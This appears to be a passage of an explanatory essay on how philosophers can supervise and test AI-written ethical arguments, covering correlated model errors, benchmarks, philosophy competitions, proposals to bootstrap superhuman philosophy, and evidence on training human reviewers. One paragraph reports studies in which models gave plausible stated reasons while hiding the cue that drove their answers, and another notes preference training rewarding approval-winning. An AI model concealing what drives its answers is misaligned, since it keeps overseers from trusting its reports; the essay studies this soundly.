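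Two-sided debate between AI systems has helped people judge some factual questions. It relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood, which is plausible when one debater can quote a passage or a statistic that settles the matter, but less plausible in ethics, where each side can start from premises that the other rejects. Debate can also reward the side that makes more claims, if people are persuaded by the number of claims regardless of their accuracy. A researcher who stages a debate should give both sides the same short word limit and restrict the debate to a single premise instead of the whole question. For example, "Can someone wrong a child by creating her, if her life is worth living?" is a better subject than "May the couple conceive?"

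### Rejecting a good argument because a machine wrote it

A supervisor can also make the opposite mistake and underrate an argument because an AI wrote it. In Meincke and colleagues' second study, with 642 participants, people who hadn't seen any advice said they would prefer a human expert to ChatGPT for 72.6% of the dilemmas. Among people who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when the advice was correctly labelled, and 46.3% did when it had no labels. Labelling the same advice therefore raised the preference for the human's by about 7 points. In *A moral Turing test*, people also agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, whether or not a human had written them.

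Prejudice against AI doesn't reliably protect people from being swayed by what it writes. Landes and colleagues showed people the same advice, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate. People rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice changed their judgments about equally under both labels.

There are good reasons not to read machine-written work, but they are not grounds for calling an argument bad once someone has read it. Patrick Lin, in the same Daily Nous thread, defended ignoring such work as a way to manage an impossible reading load, since a person with an AI system can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. Kenny Easwaran reported a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but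 only about ten were worth reading.

It is also hard to apply fairly, since nobody can reliably tell who wrote a text. Eli Alshanetsky fears that if journals insist on human authorship, editors will rely on pledges and guesses, which will favor authors they already trust.

Matthew Braham thinks philosophers should follow an example from mathematics. A mathematician used Claude to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, and other mathematicians set about checking it. Lin answered that philosophy usually has no clear, verifiable answers. This is true of its large questions, but a counterexample to a moral principle can be almost as easy to check as one in mathematics. Suppose a language model, rather than Parfit, had invented the case of the woman who could wait two months and have a healthier child. A researcher could confirm in a minute that the case is possible and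 that the victim principle allows the woman to conceive now. The researcher would still have to judge whether the woman ought to wait, but would have no reason to judge the case differently because a machine thought of it.

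## The machine learning a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs to know four facts about how a language model produces its answers, though not how to build one. Each fact affects what she can conclude from an answer.

### Four facts about an answer

The researcher already reruns her prompts because answers vary. Even the verdict can vary, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and continues from whatever it has already written. If a reply about our couple happens to start with "No", the rest will probably support "No", and a different first word might have led to an equally confident argument for "Yes". If seven runs out of ten say that the couple may conceive, she can estimate that the system would give that verdict about 70% of the time, but with only ten runs a 95% confidence interval stretches from about 35% to 93%. The count doesn't measure how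 sure the system is or how likely the claim is to be true.

Second, the model has probably been trained on the debate. Its training texts almost certainly include many discussions of Parfit's case of a woman who can have a healthier child by waiting two months to conceive. If the system answers that she ought to wait, it may be repeating the most common verdict in those texts, in which case its agreement with Parfit is not independent support for his view. To test for this, the researcher can change the case so that the child conceived two months later would have the same illness. This removes the reason to wait, so a system that still recommends waiting is repeating the usual answer. A system that stops recommending it has at least responded to the details of the case, though its principles may still come from the literature.

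Third, developers instil moral views in models during post-training, and some explain how. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of rules and principles. According to Hindustan Times' *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, versions of it have drawn on Immanuel Kant, Apple's terms of service and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the latest runs to 78 pages. IBM sells models with settings that let a business choose, for example, how to balance individual agency against social harmony. A verdict from such a model partly reflects the settings someone chose. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, though they didn't test this. The researcher should therefore look up what the developer has published about the values it trains for. If those documents already address her question,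 she will learn little more from the system's verdict than from reading them.

Supervisors also need to know that the reasoning a model states may not be what produced its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, gave plausible reasons for it and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints into questions for newer models that write out their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time. Neither experiment tested moral arguments, and later models may disclose such influences more often.

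A philosopher can assess the five pages without knowing what went on inside the machine, because an argument can be sound whatever produced it. But she can't use the stated reasons to predict the system's verdict on the next case. She can test whether a reason affects the verdict by changing the case so that the reason no longer applies. If the verdict is that the couple may conceive because nobody else is affected, she can add a grandmother who will have to give up her job to look after the child. If the verdict stays the same, either it rests on another reason or the stated one did not affect it, and she can ask which principle covers both cases.

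### What a fair test requires

Machine-learning researchers usually measure a system's ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. If they do this carelessly in ethics, they write their own moral views into the key, and the score measures how far a system agrees with them. For example, an item that asks whether the couple may conceive, with "yes" as the correct answer, rewards systems that accept the victim principle or the total principle and penalises those that accept the minimum principle.

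To avoid this, the researcher has to learn which questions in a debate are contested and which are settled. For example, supporters and opponents of the victim principle agree on whether it allows the couple to conceive. She also has to learn that a conclusion most people reject isn't an error of reasoning, and that an objection can be strong against one version of a view and irrelevant to another.

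Legal philosophy has the same problem, because judges who disagree about what law is can reach different judgments from the same statutes and precedents. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether models understand a legal philosophy and whether they can apply it. This is useful because a model might define a theory correctly and then fail to apply it when deciding a case. An ethics test could do the same by first asking the model to state the minimum principle, then asking what a defender of that principle should conclude about a new case.

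Cooper and colleagues' method of rating arguments instead of conclusions can be used to grade freer writing. Besides strength and centrality, they score a critique's correctness, clarity, "dead weight" (how much of it is irrelevant to criticising the text) and focus on a single issue, and then give it an overall rating. If the human rater found a critique very unclear, one of their measures uses only the clarity and overall scores, because nobody can reliably say whether an unintelligible objection is correct. They also multiply strength by centrality before comparing a model's scores with a person's, since two raters can agree that an objection does little damage but disagree about which of the two scores should be low.

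The method still depends on who does the rating. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the next most active rater did 211, so a model's result mostly measures agreement with her. The raters discussed large disagreements and could add a revised rating, but they kept the original so that others can see how far discussion changed their minds. A less subjective test could use seeded errors and score systems by d′, as a teacher would score trainees, but it would measure only the ability to find flaws, not the ability to come up with interesting ideas.

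### Why agreement between systems is weak evidence

Suppose the researcher puts her question to ten systems and gets the same answer from all ten, that it is permissible for the couple to conceive. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if ten people had reached the same verdict separately, because the systems learned from many of the same texts and developers train them in similar ways.

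*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A second model's opinion may therefore become less independent as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

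A standard formula shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose n answers have errors of the same variance, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ (rho). A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. The average of the n answers then has an error variance equal to that of one answer multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. For m independent answers, the multiplier would be 1 ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent answers that would be as informative:

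effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the ten systems' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6. Adding more systems hardly helps. A hundred would count as about 1.66, and the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.67 here.

In the previous section's example, ten convincing essays raised the researcher's confidence from 50% to about 98% when she wrongly treated them as independent. If they count as 1.6 essays, her confidence rises only to roughly 65%.

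Several recent papers report correlations for real models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of short texts relate, such as whether one follows from the other. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops, and *RoPoLL* (2026) compared 13 models as raters of chatbot answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. The table gives the average correlations and the effective numbers from the formula.

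| Source | Models or configurations | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *RoPoLL* | 13 | 0.49 to 0.71, depending on the dataset | 1.9 to 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

None of these tasks was in ethics. For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The models' correlation was slightly higher (0.78) on the 414 questions that passed a check for leaked answers, so leaks don't explain why it was high.

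Even unanimous agreement among models was weaker evidence than it appeared. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8%. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Panels can still be useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* did better than each of its members.

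The formula assumes that all the answers have equally variable errors and that every pair is about equally correlated. Kohli's pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method that doesn't need equal correlations gave almost the same effective number, 2.16. The formula also describes averages, so it is only an approximation for votes. More seriously for our researcher, nobody can calculate a correlation between errors without knowing which answers are wrong. The 0.6 in her example is therefore an assumption, and no study of product data can confirm it for population ethics.

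A low correlation wouldn't rule out a shared bias either. Ten bathroom scales could have independent random errors but all read two kilos too heavy because their makers calibrated them with the same faulty weight. Then ρ would be 0 and the effective number would be ten. Averaging their readings would reduce the random errors but leave the two-kilo bias. Similarly, if every developer trains its systems to avoid upsetting parents, ten systems could lean towards permitting procreation even if their other errors were unrelated.

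The researcher gains more from the ten systems by reading their arguments than by counting their votes. At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, but voting often failed to select it. If nine systems say the couple may conceive and one says they may not, she should read the dissenting argument first, since it may contain a premise the others left out. She should also choose systems from different developers. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt for the same model added less than a model from another family would.

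### The AI Philosophy Competition

Experts can also grade philosophical ability by reading whole essays, as in the AI Philosophy Competition organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, the two philosophers in Singapore mentioned earlier. Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to write most of each essay, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants had to explain in a methodology report how they produced each one. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Kenny Easwaran and Daniel Greco. The three main prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

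AI agents working on their own could enter too, but each needed a "human custodian" to supply a real name and email address. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an email from an agent called Clips, which said it had written an essay of about 2,300 words and couldn't find a custodian. In its draft methodology note, Clips claimed to have used a single session and no premises from a person. Weinberg wasn't sure whether someone was playing a joke on him. The judges have a milder version of his problem, because a methodology report is only the entrant's own account.

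A brilliant winning essay would show that some combination of person and machine can produce brilliant philosophy, but not how often. An entrant who generates 200 essays and submits the best three has shown the judges 1.5% of the output, and choosing those three may have taken more philosophical skill than any other step. The methodology reports may therefore be more useful to supervisors than the ranking, if entrants say honestly how many drafts they discarded. If the essays are poor, the fault could lie with the systems or with the people guiding them.

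The panel's interests matter too. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* calls the judges good but notes that they lean towards fairly technical areas, where language models might do better. Success in formal epistemology, which studies belief with tools such as probability theory, would be little evidence of whether a system can weigh what parents owe their children. Some judges, including Greaves, work in ethics, though, and entrants could write on any topic.

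The competition also has no human essays to compare with the machine-written ones, and the judges know that AI wrote most of every entry. Weinberg (2026), in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*, reports a new contest that comes closer to making this comparison. The Marc Sanders Foundation will offer two prizes of $20,000 in the philosophy of mind, one for work done without AI and one for work that may use it. Entrants for the second prize must remove anything that reveals whether they used AI, or which model. But they don't have to use it, so a paper written entirely by a person could win. Authors also choose which prize to compete for, and two winners are too few to show an average difference. A better experiment would have the same judges rate a mix of both kinds of paper without knowing how each was written.

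### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

All these tests rely on people who can tell good philosophy from bad. Some writers want AI systems to surpass human ability, which would make it less clear who could grade them. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, published in January 2026, explains why surpassing human ability may become necessary. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the essay.

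He sees philosophy partly as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. In machine learning, the corresponding problem is out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning how a system behaves on cases unlike those it learned from. One of his examples is manipulation. Most people agree that brainwashing is manipulative but are less sure about emotional rhetoric. A very capable system could predict how a person would respond to each possible wording, which no teacher or advertiser can do, so it would face cases that ordinary practice doesn't cover. It couldn't always ask people for guidance, since its wording of the question might determine the answer.

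Carlsmith writes of "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy because he doubts that every philosophical question has an objectively correct answer. People may still care about extending a concept in their own way, even if they can't describe how they do it. He admits that different people might extend it differently, and he doesn't try to settle whose version a system should follow. A supervisor building a test can't avoid that choice, because the graders she picks will judge answers by their own versions.

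He then separates capability (whether a system can do this kind of philosophy) from disposition (whether it does). He expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable by default, though perhaps later than people would like, and he worries more about disposition. For example, a system may find the missing premise when our researcher asks about validity, but leave it out when she asks for a leaflet for prospective parents. She should therefore test it on the kind of task she will give it. Carlsmith similarly thinks developers should collect examples of people reasoning philosophically while making practical decisions, as well as theoretical arguments from academic papers.

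Carlsmith also explains why ethics may be especially hard to evaluate. Nobody can yet check a forecast about the distant future, but a developer can grade a forecaster on shorter or older predictions. Developers never get that kind of feedback in ethics. They can find out what philosophers have come to agree on, but philosophers can agree and still be wrong. Carlsmith still thinks people can make progress now, and he doesn't think they must solve the deepest questions before building advanced systems. In his view, they need to take the next few steps well and can leave many questions for later.

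### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog, in his guest essay for Forethought (which also funded the competition), proposes a way to get systems that are better than any human philosopher. He calls it the escalating ladder. Its argument has roughly five steps:

1. People can recognise philosophy that is better than their own.
2. So philosophers can grade AI systems, and developers can use the grades to train systems that are somewhat better than most philosophers.
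3. Those systems can also recognise philosophy that is better than their own.
4. So each generation of systems can grade and improve the next.
5. As systems become more skilled, they will get closer to the right answers.

The graders are supposed to assess skill and not agreement. A Kantian should give a utilitarian system high marks if it reasons well.

Bentham's Bulldog defends the first premise by arguing that it is easier to see that Parfit does very good philosophy than to do it at his level. Carlsmith also hopes to use this gap between producing and evaluating philosophy. The premise is clearly true of some achievements. Few readers would have come up with the example of the woman who can wait two months, but most can see that it is a problem for the victim principle. But today's readers already know Parfit's reputation, which took decades of debate to build, and many might not pick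 his work out of a pile of anonymous manuscripts.

The experiments already described give reasons for doubt. The readers who preferred GPT-4o's moral advice to Appiah's may only have liked its smoother prose. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, which is close to the first rung of the ladder, training on people's preferences mainly made the model better at winning approval. But philosophers on the ladder could spend weeks on a judgment that the evaluators in that experiment made in minutes.

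Professional standards may also change during grading. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study that followed 16 philosophers for three years and had them assess anonymous philosophical responses. As they came to accept that AI was formally competent, they drew sharper boundaries around what counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have been protecting their profession, or they may have realized, once machines could easily produce tidy arguments, that tidiness was never the main point. The study is too small to settle which, but either way, a developer who trained a system on their grades would have been using standards that changed over the three years.

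Researchers could test the first premise directly. Experts who disagree with one another would choose pairs of unpublished papers in which they all think one paper is much better. Undergraduates who couldn't have written either paper would then try to pick the better one without knowing who wrote them. If they often succeeded, even when the better paper was the worse written, that would be real evidence for the premise, at least below the experts' level. The test wouldn't work above that level, because nobody could make the answer key.

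Step 3 needs separate evidence, because machines might lack an ability that people have. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself and underrated those more accurate. It couldn't give credit for a right answer to a question it had got wrong. A ladder that graded conclusions would fail for this reason. A grader who assesses reasoning might do better, since people can follow proofs they couldn't have found. But Claude Opus 4 praised the mistaken objection about Aunt Dahlia, so a model can also misjudge reasoning that people assess easily.

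Small chances of failure would also add up. If each generation had a 90% chance of passing on good standards to the next, and these chances were independent, good standards would survive ten generations only about 35% of the time.

Bentham's Bulldog concedes that step 5 could fail because the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian may be equally skilled. He suggests training several systems and trusting them where they converge. The work on correlated errors gives reason to trust this check less, because systems on the ladder would share ancestors, graders and much of their training, so they could converge on a mistake their first human graders made. Convergence would be stronger evidence if separate groups of philosophers with opposing views had started separate ladders.

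### Shulman's plan

Bentham's Bulldog thinks it is arguably more promising to follow Carl Shulman's plan and trust whichever system does best on checkable questions. These might come from mathematics, physical science and forecasting. As he describes the plan, the systems would be superintelligent and have different "epistemic constitutions", or sets of rules for forming beliefs. One might give great weight to intuitions about cases and another to general principles. They might also differ in how they trade simplicity against fit with the data.

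The crucial premise is that the method that works best on questions whose answers can be checked also works best on questions whose answers can't. Cooper and colleagues' results give this premise mixed support, because stronger models generally judged critiques better but reasoning at length made little difference.

The plan also can't choose between methods that differ only in ethics. Suppose two systems reason identically about planets, proofs and elections. In ethics, one trusts its reaction to Parfit's woman and concludes that she ought to wait, while the other trusts the principle that wrong acts must have victims. They will get the same score on every checkable question. The test could still eliminate systems that reason badly everywhere, which would be worth doing. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests mixing the views of the best systems, but systems that excel at the same tests may share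 blind spots, which the mixture would keep.

### One expert or a mixed team

Either one supervisor has to understand both philosophy and machine learning, or a philosopher and a machine learning specialist have to understand each other. Some people have both kinds of training, such as David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, who predicts in *AI for Philosophy* (2026) that AI systems will drive a significant part of philosophical research. Such people seem to be scarce. David Chalmers told the *New York Times* that demand for philosophers trained in AI probably exceeds supply, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Czy AI może mieć moralność?* (Polish for "Can AI have morality?"). Rzeczpospolita also reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic each employ at least six philosophers.

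There is little direct evidence on whether a single expert in both fields or a team works better, so the choice depends on the task. A single expert has an advantage when an observation could have a technical or a moral explanation. Suppose a system permits conceiving when the couple must act to conceive, but not when they must act to prevent conception. A philosopher may attribute this to a view about doing and allowing, and a machine-learning researcher may attribute it to word order. Someone who knows both fields will think of both explanations and run a test to distinguish them. In a team, each member may assume that the other has already checked.

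A team is better at building a benchmark, because the work takes more knowledge of each field than most individuals have. The philosopher can identify which answers are contested, and her colleague can test whether a system could score well by exploiting style or remembering published cases. A second person's errors also differ somewhat from the first's. If two people's errors correlate at 0.2, within the range for human forecasters, their judgments count as 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 independent ones, slightly more than the ten systems in the earlier example. They should write down their verdicts before discussing them, because once one has persuaded the other, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

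## Whether these skills can be taught

No one seems to have published a controlled trial comparing people trained to supervise AI work in ethics with similar people who weren't. The closest work by subject is probably *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025), which describes three pilot studies of exercises meant to cultivate moral judgment in people who oversee AI systems. The pilots explored whether the exercises could make participants more engaged and more aware of ethical issues. Someone could improve in both ways and still not notice when a word changes meaning between two premises of an argument.

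Larger and more rigorous studies exist for related skills, such as analysing arguments, refereeing papers, forecasting and working with automated systems. None used AI-written work on ethics. Most report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.3 means that the average trained person scores higher than about 62% of untrained people, and an effect size of 0.7 means about 76%.

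### Studying philosophy

Philosophy graduates do very well on reasoning tests, but they may have reasoned well before they started. Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez gave a test of reflectiveness to students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course, and the students already scored far above the population average. Such tests consist of questions with tempting wrong answers, such as how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The correct answer is 5 minutes, but many people say 100.

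Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, tried to separate the effect of studying philosophy from this self-selection. They used records of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges, including 4,843 philosophy majors, and compared students' results at the end of college after adjusting for their results at the start. The adjustment should remove much of the influence of family background and earlier schooling, which have mostly had their effect by the first year.

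After the adjustment, philosophy majors still did better than other students on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school (effect size 0.48), and on the LSAT, a law school admission test that is mostly about logic (0.35). They ranked first among 57 majors on both. On two questionnaires, they also reported slightly more curiosity, rigour and open-mindedness (0.24 and 0.21). They had no advantage on the quantitative section of the GRE, which counts against the idea that they had simply become more motivated to do well on tests.

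Prinzing and Vazquez also considered whether only the best philosophy students take the GRE and LSAT, and found no sign of it. But they adjusted the LSAT scores for the SAT, the college entrance test, which has no section on logical reasoning. If philosophy majors were already better at logic when they started college, the results could make it look as if philosophy had taught them. The SAT also measures verbal ability imperfectly, but this probably matters less. Suppose philosophy majors start half a standard deviation ahead in verbal ability, and 90% of the variation in SAT scores reflects real ability. Adjusting for the SAT would then leave about a tenth of their lead, or 0.05, far less than 0.48.

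This is good evidence that several years of philosophy improve some kinds of reasoning, but we can infer little from it about what a ten-week course could do. Prinzing and Vazquez also didn't compare students who focused on ethics with those who focused on other branches of philosophy. Good test scores don't guarantee good moral judgment, since even professional philosophers' verdicts can depend on the order in which they read two cases.

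### Practising on real arguments

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a skill closer to a supervisor's first job, which is to find the argument in the prose. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they diagrammed arguments from philosophy texts, including Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". Each claim had its own box, with the reasons for it and the objections to it underneath. Claims that the argument needed but the author never stated went in boxes with dashed borders. In our researcher's five pages on barely good lives, the premise that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody would go in a dashed box.

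By the end of the seminar, the students answered 2.6 more LSAT logic questions correctly than at the start, while 56 comparison students improved by 0.5 (effect size 0.71). Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students at random, so they recruited the comparison students mainly from people who had wanted a place in the seminar. The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, which may have left them more room to improve. Adjusting for this reduced their advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

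The researchers also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 essays from an ordinary philosophy lecture course. Both groups had read the same texts and written on the same topics, and the marker didn't know who had written what. The seminar students' essays were better organised and showed a more accurate understanding of the arguments, with an overall effect size of 0.87. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.48.

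Nobody knows how much the diagrams contributed, because the students also received detailed comments every week and the comparison students had no intensive training in argument analysis. The seminar was also labor-intensive, taking each student about 100 hours, with three instructors helping each class of 15. Tim van Gelder (2015) writes in *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills* that instructors who are good at drawing such diagrams are in short supply.

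Most teaching is less intensive, and its effects are smaller. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of earlier studies. According to a German university's summary of that work, Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), the average effect on general critical thinking was 0.30 across 341 studies. The effect was 0.57 for courses that combined discussion, realistic problems and mentoring, though only 19 studies tested the full combination. Teaching worked best when teachers stated general principles and then applied them to concrete topics.

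The supervisor's other early task is posing questions, and the same summary describes an experiment on teaching this skill. More than 900 twelfth-grade chemistry students took the same lessons, but some first learned a scheme for classifying and constructing questions. Later they all had to question claims about topics like a chocolate diet. The trained students were much better at asking complex, critical questions. But their test closely resembled their training, so the skill may not carry over to writing prompts about ethical topics like procreation.

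Studies without a comparison group tend to make courses look better than they are. In Abrami and colleagues' initial collection, these studies found an average effect of 0.39, compared with 0.30 in randomised experiments. One reason may be that critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college education, as Huber and Kuncel's *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016) found. The paper also found that curriculum-wide efforts to improve critical thinking don't necessarily add lasting gains. A doctoral student who takes a course on supervising AI will also read many articles that year, and may improve because of them.

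### Training referees with seeded errors

The *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) ran the trial most relevant to finding errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published papers about medical trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. They randomly assigned about 600 of the journal's referees to a one-day workshop, a package of exercises to do at home, or no training. All the referees reviewed one paper before the training, and those who stayed in the study reviewed a second two to three months after it and a third about six months later.

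| | No training | Workshop | Home package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper, out of 9 | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in the third paper, out of 9 | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Referees who recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

The training helped at first, but even the trained referees missed about two thirds of the major errors. Most of them had expected it to improve their reviews, so a supervisor's feeling that a course has helped her isn't proof that it did.

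Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent by the third paper. This may be slightly too pessimistic. The average difference between trained and untrained referees fell from about 0.9 errors found to a little under 0.6, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the first review and for multiple comparisons. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), which reviews ten randomised trials, gives averages of 3.25 errors for trained referees and 2.7 for untrained ones, which match the third paper if the two trained groups are combined. Its 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.20 to 0.90, excludes zero. Some benefit therefore probably survived, but only about half an error out of nine. Cochrane has low confidence in this result and found no other randomised trial that measured error detection.

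The trained referees also became harsher, and this lasted. For the third paper, 91% of the home-package group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Harshness was the right response because all the papers deserved rejection. But without any good papers in the trial, nobody can calculate d′ or tell how much the referees had learned to distinguish good papers from bad ones.

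The referees who dropped out had found fewer errors in the first paper than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later figures describe a better-than-average group. Some referees may also have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, a later analysis of the same trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported that the referees most often spotted biased randomisation, a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments. They warned editors not to assume that referees will notice errors about a study's context. Similarly, an ethicist may learn to spot a familiar fallacy more easily than a moral premise that nobody in her field questions.

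A tool may help more than a lecture. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) found that junior researchers who had trained with a structured online checklist detected incomplete reports of medical trials more accurately than journals' usual referees and editors did. The study didn't separate the effect of the training from that of the tool. But Cochrane found that emailing referees a reminder to use a checklist probably has little or no effect. A course for supervisors could therefore give them a form with a question about each of the seven common errors and require them to answer every one.

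### An hour of training for forecasters

Short training has worked better in forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers for four forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Volunteers chose from 100 to 150 questions a year and gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. The organisers randomly assigned them to a training group or a control group. The training took less than an hour and taught principles such as starting from how often similar events have happened and averaging independent evidence.

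Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the control group's. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. For example, someone who gives an event a 70% chance of happening, and so a 30% chance of not happening, scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)², or 0.18, if it happens and 0.98 if it doesn't.

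Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training improved both calibration and resolution in the first two tournaments. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. She has good resolution if she gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't, which is close to what d′ measures for arguments. The gain in resolution matters because a forecaster can improve her score by becoming more cautious, without learning to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

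It isn't clear why an hour of training helped forecasters when a day did so little for referees. The trials used different measures, so perhaps both effects were modest and the forecasting tournaments had more data to detect one. The forecasters could also see their scores and rankings as they went along, which the referees could not. This feedback gave the trained forecasters many chances to practise the principles and learn from the results, but the control group received it too, so the comparison doesn't show how much it contributed. The forecasters were also keen volunteers, most with some graduate education, and Chang and colleagues counted only those who had tried more than 30 questions in a year.

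### Experiencing a machine's failures

Experience seems to reduce automation bias more than warnings do. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students operated a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated assistant raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the assistant could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

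When the assistant missed a fault in the test that followed, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the assistant missed another later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from the training.

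Then the assistant gave a false diagnosis, which 74% of all participants accepted. The students who had experienced missed alarms were no less likely to accept it. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not appear to watch more closely for missed alarms. If supervisors are similar, someone who has caught a language model inventing a reference will check references more carefully but may keep trusting its reasoning.

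About a fifth of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to refute it. Similarly, a supervisor can open every source an essay cites and still not notice that one contradicts the essay.

These experiments were very small, and a later review, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Both findings can be true, because training can make one kind of mistake rarer without preventing the bias altogether.

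The evidence about language models is thinner. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues reported a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnoses were right about 73% of the time, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no errors. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it didn't fully protect them from being misled.

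### Transfer

A course is useful only if its students can apply what they learned to tasks unlike the ones they practised. Psychologists call this transfer. The reading studies that Rosenshine and colleagues reviewed suggest that transfer is limited, since students gained much less on standardised tests than on tests the experimenters wrote. Abrami and colleagues found an average effect size of 0.57 for critical thinking about a particular subject, almost twice the 0.30 they found for critical thinking in general. The two averages come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is rough.

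Cullen and colleagues cite studies in which the same students took two tests after learning to draw argument diagrams. The training's effect was a third as large on the LSAT's logic questions as on a popular test of critical thinking. They attribute the gap partly to the popular test, whose two versions share identical or nearly identical questions. The choice of test can make a course look much better or worse.

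A supervisor needs her skills to transfer to new topics, to errors that nobody planted and to AI systems that didn't exist when she took the course. Some of them probably will. If she has learned to replace the word "free" with its definition throughout an argument about kidney sales, she can do the same with "worth living" in population ethics. But she has to know something about population ethics to choose which definitions to try, and an exercise about kidney sales won't teach her that.

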